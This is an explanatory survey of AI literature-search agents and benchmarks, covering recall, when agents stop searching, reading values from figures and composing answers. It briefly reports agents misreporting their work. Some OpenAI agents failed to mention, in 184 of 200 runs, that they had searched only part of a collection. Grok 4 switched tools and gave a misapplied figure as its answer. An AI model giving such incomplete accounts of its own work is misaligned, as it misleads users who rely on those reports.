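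| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 times | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 times | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 times | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, made to read every document | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 times | $29 |

The agents judged individual documents well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 93% to 94% on samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant. In the full task, the highest F1 score was 64%.

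The two OpenAI agents read a small sample, wrote rules to filter the rest, and refined the rules after checking some matches, so the model never read most of the documents. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to full size, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for one agent and from 84% to 53% for the other. Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of smaller models to read, and its recall hardly changed with collection size.

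Dividing the reading among models did not guarantee a good result. In the drug-reaction task, Opus screened the papers by keyword and sent only excerpts to the smaller models. Of the 232 papers it missed, 196 had passed the keyword screen, but a smaller model had rated them too low.

For a small library, having a cheap model read everything may be the best way to find every match. This approach matched the recall of Opus at less than a tenth of the cost, and a stronger model could then remove the false matches. For an ordinary question, it would usually be wasteful, because reading every page of MOSAIC's 124 papers once would take 0.8 to 3.2 million tokens, or 3 to 11 times what VecTree-RAG used per question.

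### How an agent decides to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. VisDocAgentBench allows 12 steps and VecTree-RAG allows 30 rounds. If VecTree-RAG reaches its limit, the harness returns the last text the model wrote, so the answer can be an unfinished note.

A prompt can also encourage the model to answer sooner. VecTree-RAG's prompt tells the model to stop once it has enough information, and never to retrieve more than five pages without summarizing. From the tenth tool call onward, the harness adds a reminder to write the answer. Within these limits, the model stops when it judges the information sufficient.

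Some runs end before the agent decides to stop, usually because the search history no longer fits in the model's context window. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) counts these separately from runs that reach a limit on turns or time.

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) measured how well Search-R1, a small agent that can search Wikipedia up to four times, decides when to stop. After each search, Luo asked a model to answer from the results so far, without showing that answer to the agent. On 200 HotpotQA questions, 27% of the agent's searches came when the model could already answer correctly. On 60 questions, the extra searches were only wasted effort. On ten, the model had been right earlier, but the agent's final answer was wrong.

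Fixed budgets gave these results on the same questions:

| Searches allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

Stopping at the best moment for each question would have given 51.5% accuracy, but no real agent could do that because it would need to know the right answers. The model got 18.5% right without searching, so in some of the "wasted" searches the agent may have had a correct answer but still lacked a source, which it would need in a literature search.

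Luo then trained a second model to detect when the agent had enough evidence and to list what was missing. On 800 other questions, this model cut the number of searches by 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and in 27 of those cases the evidence did not yet give the right answer. In an earlier trial, a model trained only to output "stop" or "continue" almost halved searches, but accuracy fell by five points. Recognizing when there is enough evidence is evidently hard, even when a question needs only two Wikipedia passages.

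### People and agents with the same search tool

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) directly compares agents with people, who also have to decide when to stop searching. Its benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDFs. The documents are mostly financial reports, government records, legal files and similar material, and few resemble scientific papers. About 17% of the questions need more than one page, and 9% need more than one document.

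People and agents answered the same 500 test questions using the same BM25 search tool. The agents searched the text and then looked at images of the pages. The best agent, using Gemini 3 Pro, answered 82.2% correctly, the same as the people, but only the people got 54 of the questions right and only the agent got another 53. When people were given the right pages, they scored 99.4%, so most of the remaining errors came from the search or from the extra effort it required.

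Gemini 3 Pro, working as an agent, needed more searching than people to reach the same score. After one query, people had about 50% of the answers and the agent had about 12%. The agent caught up only when it could take about nine steps. Part of this gap may come from habit, because an agent with ten steps available has little reason to answer after the first.

To measure how well effort was spent, the MADQA researchers sorted the questions from fewest steps to most and tracked how accuracy changed along the way. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ȳ* as the average, they calculated

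$$D_0=0,\qquad D_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-\bar y),\qquad K=\max_k D_k-\min_k D_k$$

If an agent gets five of ten questions right and those five took the fewest steps, *D* climbs to 2.5 and returns to 0, so *K* is 2.5. If right and wrong answers alternate, *K* is only 0.5. A high *K* usually means that the agent searched longest on the questions it got wrong. People scored 14.6 and the agents between 22.9 and 73.2. A low *K* alone doesn't show that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails at every level of effort can have one too.

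When a search failed, people quickly changed their approach, while agents often made small changes to the same query. The more accurate agents changed their queries more. Weak agents could also stop too soon. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, declined to answer 48% of the questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate when it had more freedom in how to read the documents. It got 80.6% right with the simple search tool, but 70.5% when it wrote code to divide the documents among further model calls. The second setup processed more than 270 million tokens and cost $850.

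Questions that needed several documents were much harder for some systems than for others. M3DocRAG, a static system that searches page images, scored 62% overall but 35% on these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the search tool scored 81% overall and 82% on these questions. A capable agent can evidently combine about two documents without much loss, although MADQA doesn't test questions that need five to seven papers, as MOSAIC does. The models tested in MADQA date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may waste fewer steps.

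### Stopping too late and too early

BrowseComp-Plus lets researchers check every search an agent makes during a long run against known evidence. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes it as 830 complex questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, with human-verified evidence for each question. The questions come from web browsing, so results on them are only a rough guide to how well agents search scientific literature.

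*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six agents on a set of questions, all with the same search tool. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with useful evidence, of which 2.9 are gold, meaning they are enough to work out the answer.

| Agent | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
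| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

The most accurate agent ran the fewest searches. Depending on the agent, 77% to 94% of searches added no new evidence. In their first five searches, agents found about half the evidence they would have found after 25. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were two to three times as long as those that ended in a correct one, mostly because the agent kept searching after it had found its last useful document.

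The long searches were probably more a result of failure than a cause of it, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to continue. Finding the evidence mattered far more than the length of the search. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Searching for too long can still prevent an agent from answering. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because it had filled its context window. In many of these runs, it had already found a gold document. Snippets from its many searches took up 85% of its context, more than the documents it opened.

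Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 would keep at least 97%. These figures are optimistic for questions that need several papers, because Liu and Zhu count an answer as kept once the agent has found its first gold document, even if it went on to find others that it needed.

An agent can also stop too early because it has settled on the wrong answer. One question gave clues about a region's capital, population growth and border with part of another country, and asked for an official bird. GLM 5.1 decided that the region was Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one and reached the right one, Idaho, after 37 searches. On another question, Kimi again kept trying new possibilities, but ran 90 searches without an answer, while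 GLM solved it in 37.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes a similar difference on BrowseComp-Plus. When a guess didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original question, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept researching the same guess. A limit on searches would save some of that effort but would not correct the guess. If several searches add nothing, an agent that still lacks evidence should probably start again from the question, and one that has the evidence should check it and answer.

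### What another search buys and costs

Another search can find a missing paper, but it also adds irrelevant text for the model to read. The experiments gave conflicting results on how harmful that text is.

When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the documents for each BrowseComp-Plus question directly, it answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with only the gold documents and 87.5% with all the useful documents, about twice as many documents. In the IRPAPERS test, GPT-4.1 did better with five pages than with the gold page alone. In Luo's test, the model kept searching and then gave a wrong answer on ten of 200 questions that it could have answered correctly earlier. The clearest sign that extra material does harm is the 232-passage search on MOSAIC, where about 98% of what the model received was not gold.

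These results are compatible if a few extra documents on the same subject do little harm and a large amount of unrelated text does more. None of the experiments varied only the amount of irrelevant text, so the point at which it becomes harmful is unknown. An agent can reduce the risk by searching widely and opening only the most promising pages, as VecTree-RAG does.

Cost grows faster than the number of searches, because the model usually receives its whole history again at every step. If each step adds *t* tokens, then *n* steps require the model to process

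$$t+2t+\dots+nt=\frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per step, ten steps take 110,000 tokens and 20 steps take 420,000. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the price but not the amount of text in the final prompt.

A cheap model can cost more than an expensive one if it searches for too long. On PaperFindingBench, a ReAct agent using Llama 4 Scout cost $2.82 per request and scored 5.4, while the same kind of agent using GPT-5 cost $0.43 and scored 26.4. Bragg and colleagues found that weaker models often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

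How long an agent should keep searching depends on whether it can tell what is missing. If it is comparing five named anodes, it can list them and search until it has a source for each one. An agent asked to find every paper on a topic has no list to check against, and several searches without a new result may only mean that its queries use the wrong terms.

An agent that searches only part of a collection should report how much it covered, but some rarely do. Zhang and colleagues checked the final messages of 200 runs by the two OpenAI agents, which had read only a small part of most collections. In 184 of those runs, the agent didn't mention that its search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete.

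## Reading figures and tables once the paper is found

After finding Paper A, the sodium-cell paper, an agent still has to find the capacity plot, enlarge it, work out the scale of each axis and read off the cycle at which the curve falls to 96 units. It should also check that the plot shows the cell in the question, because almost any capacity plot will yield a plausible number. If the plot shows a different cell, the agent should reject it and search again.

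### Separating finding from reading

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks from the company Edison Scientific. The same figure and table questions come in three versions, to separate finding a paper from reading it. The model gets an image of the figure or table, the PDF of the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it has to find the paper itself.

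There are 101 figure questions and 100 table questions, all with free-form answers. The question writers, who had or were working towards PhDs in biology or related fields, had to make sure each figure question could be answered only from the figure, not from the main text. These questions are therefore a stricter test of reading than most in IRPAPERS, where a transcript of the page was usually enough.

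On Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores highest on every version of the figure questions. A different model leads each version of the table questions.

| What the model gets | Figure questions (GPT-5.2) | Table questions (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the figure or table | 66.3% | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| PDF of the whole paper | 64.4% | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
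| Only the question | 42.6% | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 answered 67 questions correctly when given the figure, 65 when given the whole paper, and 43 when it had to find the paper itself. The difference of two between the first two scores could easily be chance. Having to find the paper led to 22 fewer correct answers, but GPT-5.2 got 34 questions wrong even when given the figure, so it lost more answers in reading than in finding.

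Laurent and colleagues conclude that performance drops most when a model has to identify the source and then locate the right figure, table or supplement in a long document. For GPT-5.2 on figures, nearly all of the drop comes from having to identify the source.

If GPT-5.2 reads figures as well in papers it finds itself as in papers it is given, it reached the right figure for about two-thirds of the questions (43/65). For some of the other third, it may have found the paper but been able to open it only as text.

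The main difficulty with tables is finding them. Each table score is the best of five models, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have lost at least 7 points when it got the paper instead of the table, and Claude Opus 4.6 at least 18 when it got only the question. Tables are probably easier to read than plots because their values are printed, whereas plot values often have to be estimated.

Supplementary files are harder still. LABBench2 has 125 questions whose answers are in a paper's supplementary text, figures, tables or data files. GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest on these, at 36.8%, compared with 85.1% on questions about the main text of papers. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the variety of file types causes the difficulty, since supplements can be PDFs, spreadsheets or plain data files. The benchmark has no version of these questions that supplies the file, so the score doesn't show whether models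 fail to find the files or fail to read them. An agent whose index holds only the main PDFs can't find the answers to most of these questions.

### Tools, harnesses and newer models

The same model can get quite different scores on the same images. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reports a June 2026 run in which GPT-5.2, given the image and no tools, answered 52.5% of the figure questions correctly. The leaderboard score is 66.3%, but the closest run by Laurent and colleagues, also without tools, scored 56.4%. The gap between the two runs without tools is 3.9 points, or four questions, which is less than the standard error of 5 points.

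The other 10 points probably come from tools and longer reasoning. The leaderboard lists each model twice, once in a basic version and once with tools and high reasoning effort, and the 66.3% is presumably from the second. With code, a model can crop and enlarge part of a figure or measure distances in it. Cropping made little difference in VisDocAgentBench, but there the agent only had to recognize a page, not read a value from it.

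Edison Scientific's leaderboard has no models newer than early 2026, and its best average is 60.9%. Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The launch table, as transcribed in Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), lists the model at 86.2% on LABBench2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (84.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (82.1%).

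Newer models are probably better, but it isn't clear by how much. Google's table gives each model one overall score for the benchmark, without specifying which tasks it covers or whether the models had tools. The lowest of the six models scored 80.1%, while the best scores on the leaderboard were below 50% for several groups of tasks, including supplementary files and biological databases. Either models have improved greatly on those tasks or Google's score leaves some of them out.

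Google's table also includes CharXiv, a test of reasoning about complex charts. Without tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.8% and Claude Opus 5 83.7%. These models can evidently interpret most charts, but GPT-5.2 is not in the table, so the scores don't show how much reading has improved since the LABBench2 runs.

### Getting a number out of a plot

A vision-language model can estimate a value by looking at a plot, much as a person would. It can also measure the plot with code, which is more precise. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, describe a system called Beaver that does this to turn clinical-trial papers into database records. Its code works on the pixels of the image:

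1. It looks for a long column of dark pixels, which is the vertical axis, and for the short tick marks beside it.
2. It matches two ticks with their printed values and calculates how many pixels make one unit.
3. At each labelled time point, it scans a narrow vertical band for dark pixels and groups them into markers.
4. It converts the row at the center of each marker into a value.

If ticks with values *v*₁ and *v*₂ are at pixel rows *y*₁ and *y*₂, a marker at row *y* has the value

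$$v=v_1+\frac{y_1-y}{y_1-y_2}\,(v_2-v_1)$$

Suppose Paper A's plot has a tick for 80 units at row 500 and one for 120 units at row 100, counting from the top. Each unit then spans 10 pixels, so the threshold of 96 units is at row 340. If the curve reaches that row at column 870, and the horizontal axis starts with cycle 0 at column 50 and has 2 pixels per cycle, the curve crosses the threshold at cycle 410.

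The curve is shallow, falling from 104 units near cycle 290 to 96 near cycle 410, or about one unit every 15 cycles. So an agent that misjudges the height by two units, which is easy to do by eye, will be wrong by about 30 cycles.

Zhang and Liu tested Beaver on 23 papers about Alzheimer's disease, comparing its records with those of expert curators on 20 attributes, such as the drug, the trial's outcome measure and the result. They paired each of the curators' rows with the most similar row from the system. For a numerical attribute with true value *r* and extracted value *r̂*, the score is

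$$s=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\hat r-r|}{|r|}\right)$$

A reading of 400 scores 0.98 if the curators recorded 410. A reading of 0.3 scores only 0.5 if they recorded 0.2, although the two points may be a few pixels apart on the plot. The overall score averages all attributes over all the curators' rows, so a missing row lowers it but an extra row does not.

| System, all using GPT-5.4 | Score out of 100 |
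|---|---|
| Beaver | 81.0 |
| Beaver without a record of where each value came from | 70.7 |
| Beaver without its text, table and figure tools | 66.1 |
| Beaver without its fixed stages | 60.5 |
| Codex | 58.6 |
| Copilot CLI, the agent that Beaver is built on | 57.4 |

The fixed stages, which start with facts about the whole paper and then move to individual results, made the largest difference. Removing the tools lowered the score by 15 points, but the tools include a converter that splits the paper into sections and a table viewer, so only part of that drop is due to plots.

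The effect shows more directly in a plot from one trial in the test, which gives patients' average change on a cognitive test at every visit for each treatment group. The curators recorded 80 rows for the paper. The best of the ordinary agents wrote 15 rows, covering only the final visit, and scored 0.30 out of 1. Beaver wrote 80 rows and scored 0.82. Without its tools, it wrote 50 rows, but it estimated the values by eye and left out the number of patients at each visit, and its score fell to 0.50. All of these agents had the paper, so search doesn't explain any of the difference.

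The comparison with ordinary agents is biased in Beaver's favor because Beaver improved its own prompts and code over 34 rounds of testing on eight papers that are also among the 23 in the final test. The paper in this example is one of those eight. The comparison between the full system and the versions with parts removed is fairer, because those versions went through similar tuning.

Some of Beaver's score also comes from rules that fill in missing values. If a row has a starting value and a change, code adds them to get the final value, which is sound. Another rule copies the number of patients randomized into an empty field for the number observed. The copied number will be wrong whenever patients have dropped out, and a reader can't tell from the number alone that the paper didn't report it.

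Measuring accurately doesn't help if the agent misunderstands how the results are organized. The curators recorded 31 rows for another paper because it reported the same measurement for different sets of patients, such as all those analyzed and only those who completed the trial. Beaver merged these into 14 rows and scored 0.48.

### When the agent should look at figures

Beaver starts with a paper that someone has already chosen. An agent that searches a large library also has to decide which figures to open. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes how Edison Scientific extended its literature agent to read figures and tables. The previous version, PaperQA2, read only text. PaperQA3 covers more than 150 million papers and patents.

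In PaperQA3, the language model running the agent chooses when to draw on figures, and the system adds them to its context only then. The system doesn't show the model every figure from every candidate paper, because each unrelated figure could confuse it. Searching the figures with image embeddings, a seemingly easy alternative, is less reliable in a library of millions of documents because many figures have vague content or badly worded captions.

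That choice fits the evidence from Mainz, where embeddings of cropped figures rarely found the right one. But if the system can find a figure only by first finding its paper through text, it will miss figures in papers whose text does not suggest they are relevant. White and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the two designs.

White and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold2, a system for predicting protein structures that came out in 2021. One of its components, invariant point attention, processes positions in a way that doesn't depend on how the protein is rotated or shifted. Many researchers thought it was the key to AlphaFold2's success and built on the idea. The AlphaFold2 paper includes a test of the system without this component. According to White and colleagues, removing it had only a small effect, but the paper shows this only in Figure 4a and doesn't mention it in the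 text.

When asked how much removing the component affected accuracy, PaperQA3 found the paper and determined from Figure 4a that the effect was modest. It then zoomed in to estimate the number. It also found that the loss was larger without recycling, the step in which AlphaFold2 repeatedly refines its own prediction. An agent that read only the text would probably have repeated the common view that the component was essential.

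The question names the paper, so the example mainly tests how well the agent reads, not how well it searches. White and colleagues report that the high-effort version of PaperQA3 scored highest on every part of LABBench2 they tried. It scored 15 to 45 points higher than PaperQA2, and it also improved on questions that need only text, so reading figures can't explain all of the gains. PaperQA3 also uses newer language models and has more freedom to inspect documents and decide when to answer.

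Four of the five people who announced PaperQA3 also co-wrote LABBench2, so they know exactly what the benchmark rewards. They probably developed the agent with similar questions in mind, so PaperQA3's lead needs to be confirmed on a test made by other people.

### Rejecting the wrong figure

An agent that opens the wrong figure can still produce a precise answer with a citation. For example, it might open a plot for a sodium cell with a carbon anode instead of tin. That curve also crosses 96 units, and a model told to find the crossing will usually report it.

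*A Multimodal Literature Agent as Substrate for Autonomous Biology Research* (ICML 2026) describes an agent designed to avoid this. It passes a figure to a vision-language model that can zoom in over several rounds. The model can also decline to answer, which signals to the agent that the search returned the wrong figure.

An invented example shows how abstaining can help. An agent opens the right figure for 70 of 100 questions and reads two-thirds of those figures correctly. If it always answers, it gets 47 right and 53 wrong, and 30 of the wrong answers come from the wrong figure. If it instead rejects all 30 wrong figures and searches again, it might find the right figure for half of those questions. It would then answer ten more correctly and five incorrectly, and leave 15 unanswered, for a total of 57 right and 28 wrong.

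Real models also reject some correct figures, which reduces the gain. And abstaining does nothing about the 23 figures that were correct but misread.

The agent scored 62.5% on LABBench2's figure questions, 88.8% on its table questions and 88.6% on its text questions. It beat the best public results its developers compared it with by 4.4, 9.5 and 4.1 points respectively. The previous best on figures was therefore 58.1%, well above the leaderboard's top score of 42.6%, so the comparison probably included specialized agents such as PaperQA3.

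The agent's scores are close to the best leaderboard scores for models that were handed the paper (64.4% for figures and 88.0% for tables). If the agent had to find the papers itself, as the option to reject search results suggests, a good literature agent may be able to avoid most of the loss from searching. The agent still got more than a third of the figure questions wrong. The overall scores don't show how much abstaining contributed, or how often the agent rejected the right figure.

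### What to show the reading model

The system can pass a page to the model as an image, or it can extract the text and cut out the figures. *Less Is More* (Rakshit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on M3SciQA, a benchmark of 452 questions about scientific papers. Each question comes with a figure from one paper, and the answer is in another.

Their system, TrioRAG, runs three searches for each question: one with the question, one with the figure, and one with a short description that a vision-language model writes from both. Each search uses an index that holds every page as text and as an image. The system merges the three lists of results with reciprocal rank fusion and passes the top ten pages to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Combining the question and figure into a single query instead lowered the share of correct answers from 54.9% to 20.7%.

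The researchers also tested the forms of input on the long-document benchmark MMLongBench-Doc and on AutoQA, their own set of questions about car repair manuals.

| Given to the reading model | M3SciQA | MMLongBench-Doc | AutoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | 55.75% | 34.74% | 59.48% |
| Text with cropped figures | 51.42% | 31.53% | 57.95% |
| Text with page images | 54.86% | 35.56% | 60.11% |

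In the last row, the model gets each page only once, as either text or an image, whichever ranked higher in the search.

On M3SciQA, page images and the mixture differed by four questions, too few to matter. Cropped figures did worse than page images by about 20 questions. That gap could still be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the mixture alone runs from 50.4% to 59.5%, but cropped figures also came last on the other two benchmarks. One likely reason is that cropping can separate a figure from its caption. MinerU, the parser used here, often failed to pair the two on the reference atlases.

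In IRPAPERS, by contrast, text worked better than images. The results probably differ in part because M3SciQA's answers depend more on figures and tables, but the models were also different. An agent that can request either form, as in VisDocAgentBench, can read the text first and open the image when the answer depends on a plot.

On M3SciQA, the ten retrieved pages included at least one from the right paper for about 97% of questions, so searching was not the main problem. This was mostly thanks to the text searches, since searching with the question alone found the right paper in 95% of cases. Searching with the figure found it in only 47%, because it mainly returned the paper that the figure came from.

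When the right paper was among the results, the model answered 53.2% of questions correctly. When it was missing, the model answered 14.3% correctly, but that is only two of 14 questions. (Both figures are below the 54.86% in the table, so they must come from a different run.) Nearly all the wrong answers therefore came after the search had found the right paper. Some may have occurred because the search returned the wrong page of that paper, which Rakshit and colleagues did not measure. A stronger reading model would probably answer more questions correctly from the same pages.

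## From evidence to answer: where agents fall short of the reference

An agent can find the right papers, read them correctly and still give a wrong or incomplete answer. On MOSAIC, the best agent's answers contained only 53% of the reference facts. After gathering evidence, an agent still has to make findings from different papers comparable, draw a conclusion and show where each part of the answer comes from.

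### How an agent composes an answer

Suppose someone asks which of three sodium cells with tin anodes lasts longest. Three invented papers, A, C and D, each report lifetime differently. Paper A contains the capacity plot.

| Paper | Reported lifetime |
|---|---|
| A | 410 cycles until capacity falls below 80% of its third-cycle value |
| C | 350 cycles until capacity falls below 80% of its first-cycle value |
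| D | 92% of first-cycle capacity left after 200 cycles |

Many agents work from notes, such as PaperQA2's passage summaries, while simpler agents keep whole pages in their history. A note needs to include the conditions as well as the number. If an agent's note on Paper A is just "410 cycles", the agent will rank Paper A's cell above Paper C's.

The next step is to align the numbers. By Paper C's definition, the cell in Paper A lasts only about 290 cycles. So the cell in Paper C lasts longer than the one in Paper A, although its reported number is lower. The cell in Paper D was still above 80% when the test ended. If it keeps losing capacity at the same rate, it will reach 80% at cycle

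$$n=200\times\frac{100-80}{100-92}=500$$

This is only an estimate, because battery cells can fail suddenly. Arithmetic can't correct for other differences between the tests, such as a slower charging rate in one, so the answer should mention them.

The agent then draws its conclusion, in this case that the cell in Paper D probably lasts longest. It can get this step wrong even when it has all the evidence. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a question about a geological fault. The model stated all the required evidence and every intermediate conclusion, then chose the wrong fault plane in its final answer.

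Finally, the agent cites its sources. If it cites Paper D for the claim that the paper's cell lasts 500 cycles, the citation is misleading, because the paper reports only 200 cycles of testing.

Several of these errors can occur in one run. *PaperScope* (Xiong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of Grok 4 answering a question about Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use to test learning algorithms. Grok 4 had to find which method in a collection of papers beats its main baseline by the most on Walker2d, and by how much. The reference answer is SDAR, with a gain of 723.

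Grok 4 searched the collection twice without finding the paper that had the numbers it needed. It then treated its search tool as no longer available and switched to web search. One result reported that a method called NUNO beat earlier methods by up to 93%, and Grok 4 gave that figure as its answer for Walker2d. But the 93% was the largest gain across a set of simulated tasks, not the gain on Walker2d. Grok 4 also compared this percentage with 723, which is presumably a difference in raw score.

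### How PaperScope builds its questions

PaperScope appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a collection of papers from a leading conference on language processing. It has 2,400 questions about more than 2,000 papers from AI conferences, and 1,400 of the questions need evidence from five or more papers.

To find papers that belong together, Xiong and colleagues built a graph:

1. A language model extracts 13 kinds of information from each paper, including its datasets, methods, results, formulas, figures and tables. Each item becomes a node linked to the paper.
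2. The system embeds every node and merges nodes of the same kind that are very similar. Two papers that use the same dataset then share a node.
3. A program takes 10,000 random walks of 100 steps through the graph. At each paper, there is a 30% chance that it heads for a node many papers share. Otherwise it picks any neighbour at random.
4. The program collects sets of papers that share nodes and ranks them by criteria such as diversity and overlap.

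Walks of ten steps rarely left the starting area and produced only two different sets of papers, while walks of 100 steps produced 10,000, the maximum allowed.

The questions fall into four types:

- **Reasoning** (1,000 questions) asks for a specific fact or comparison that depends on figures, tables, formulas or algorithms in several papers. The answer has to match the reference exactly.
- **Topic induction** (400) asks for the papers on a theme, which the query either names or only hints at. The score is recall.
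- **Summary** (600) asks for a trend, a comparison of methods or a comparison of results. GPT-5 grades fluency, relevance, accuracy, creativity and overall quality.
- **Solution** (400) describes a technical problem and asks for a way to solve it. GPT-5 grades the analysis and the choice of techniques.

Graduate students wrote the reasoning questions by working backwards from facts in the papers, and they had to take the key evidence from figures or tables. A language model drafted the other types of question, and experts checked them. The researchers dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 could answer after a single web search. This filter removed about 10% of the questions in one collection, and it puts those two models and closely related models at a slight disadvantage.

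Agents have two tools. The first searches a single index that holds embeddings of both text and images. When an image matches, the agent receives its OCR text and a generated caption, so a poor caption can cause the agent to skip the right figure. The second tool opens a file and returns its text and high-resolution images.

### PaperScope's scores and its zeros

Xiong and colleagues tested 16 systems on 200 questions over 202 papers. Nine were general models in a ReAct loop, and seven were systems built for research or web search. Reasoning questions make up half of the overall score, summary questions 30%, and the other two question types 10% each. The table shows nine of the systems.

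| System | Reasoning | Topic induction | Summary | Solution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 36 | 20.0 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 40.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 | 24.1 | 56.6 | 49.9 | 30.4 |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 13 | 0 | 56.3 | 59.2 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6 | 26.3 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 22.1 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 7.0 | 47.5 | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 17.8 |
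| GLM-4.5V | 0 | 0 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 14.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 11 | 0 | 5.0 | 36.6 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 has the best overall score, at 40.95. Its lead comes entirely from reasoning, where it answered 36 of 100 questions correctly and no other system answered more than 13.

Zero scores make the ranking hard to interpret. Seven of the 16 systems scored zero on topic induction, including o3 deep research, which had the second-highest score on reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored zero on both reasoning and topic induction and finished below GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model from 2024.

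A score of zero on reasoning is not very surprising, because most systems did very badly. A system that answers 3% of reasoning questions correctly has about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100 wrong (0.97^100). The zeros on topic induction are more surprising, because a system gets credit for each relevant paper it returns, and almost any working search should find a few in a collection of only 202 papers.

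The likely cause is that some systems did not call tools reliably, a problem that Xiong and colleagues report substantially lowered several models' scores. In one published trace, a model went four rounds without calling the search tool. It replied that it knew of no such papers and mentioned the date its training data ended. The researchers don't explain GPT-5.1's zeros, but it could have scored 51.8 on solution tasks without searching, since a model can propose a plausible solution from memory.

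GPT-5.1's solution score is uncertain because it is 51.84 in the main results but 12.95 in the detailed results. DeepSeek-V3.1's solution score has a similar mismatch, with 51.65 in the main results and 14.18 in the detailed ones. With the lower figures, the two models' overall scores would fall to 13.9 and 22.7, respectively.

GPT-5.1's PaperScope score probably reflects how well the model worked with this harness more than how well it reasons. GPT-5.2, a closely related model, had the best results on EpiBench, which also requires searching and comparing papers. Grok 4's score is more informative because the model did use the tools, but the Walker2d trace shows that it could also search the web, so it was not always working under the same conditions as the others.

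### What happens when the agent gets the right papers

Xiong and colleagues reran the reasoning questions under different conditions to separate the effect of searching from that of the later steps. In one test, a tool returned the right papers without any search. In another, web search replaced the local search tool. In a third, the agents got text without images.

| System | Local search | Right papers supplied | Web search | No images |
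|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 36 | 45 | 28 | 5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 11 | 15 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 5 | – |
| MiroThinker | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With the right papers, Grok 4 answered nine more questions correctly but still got 55 wrong. The researchers conclude that reasoning across papers and figures is the main bottleneck. This is convincing for Grok 4 if "reasoning" includes reading the figures. It is less convincing for the weaker systems because they also had to call a tool to get the right papers, and a model that often fails to call tools would have failed to call this one too.

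The test without images confirms that most questions depend on figures and tables. But Grok 4 scored 5 on that test and 28 with web search, which is hard to reconcile because web search also returns mostly text. The model may still have been able to open the local files, or it may have used its own web access to view the papers.

Experts also reviewed 40 of Grok 4's failures and assigned each a single cause. In 15, the agent had the right paper but couldn't get the exact value from a chart or table. In nine, it had the values but made a mistake in a calculation or inference. In eight, it either didn't search or retrieved the wrong paper. In six, it guessed despite a successful search. In the other two, the papers were too long for the model's context window, so key information was cut off.

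Xiong and colleagues posted PaperScope in April 2026 but tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Sci-MMR tested newer models on a narrower task.

### Right answers without complete evidence

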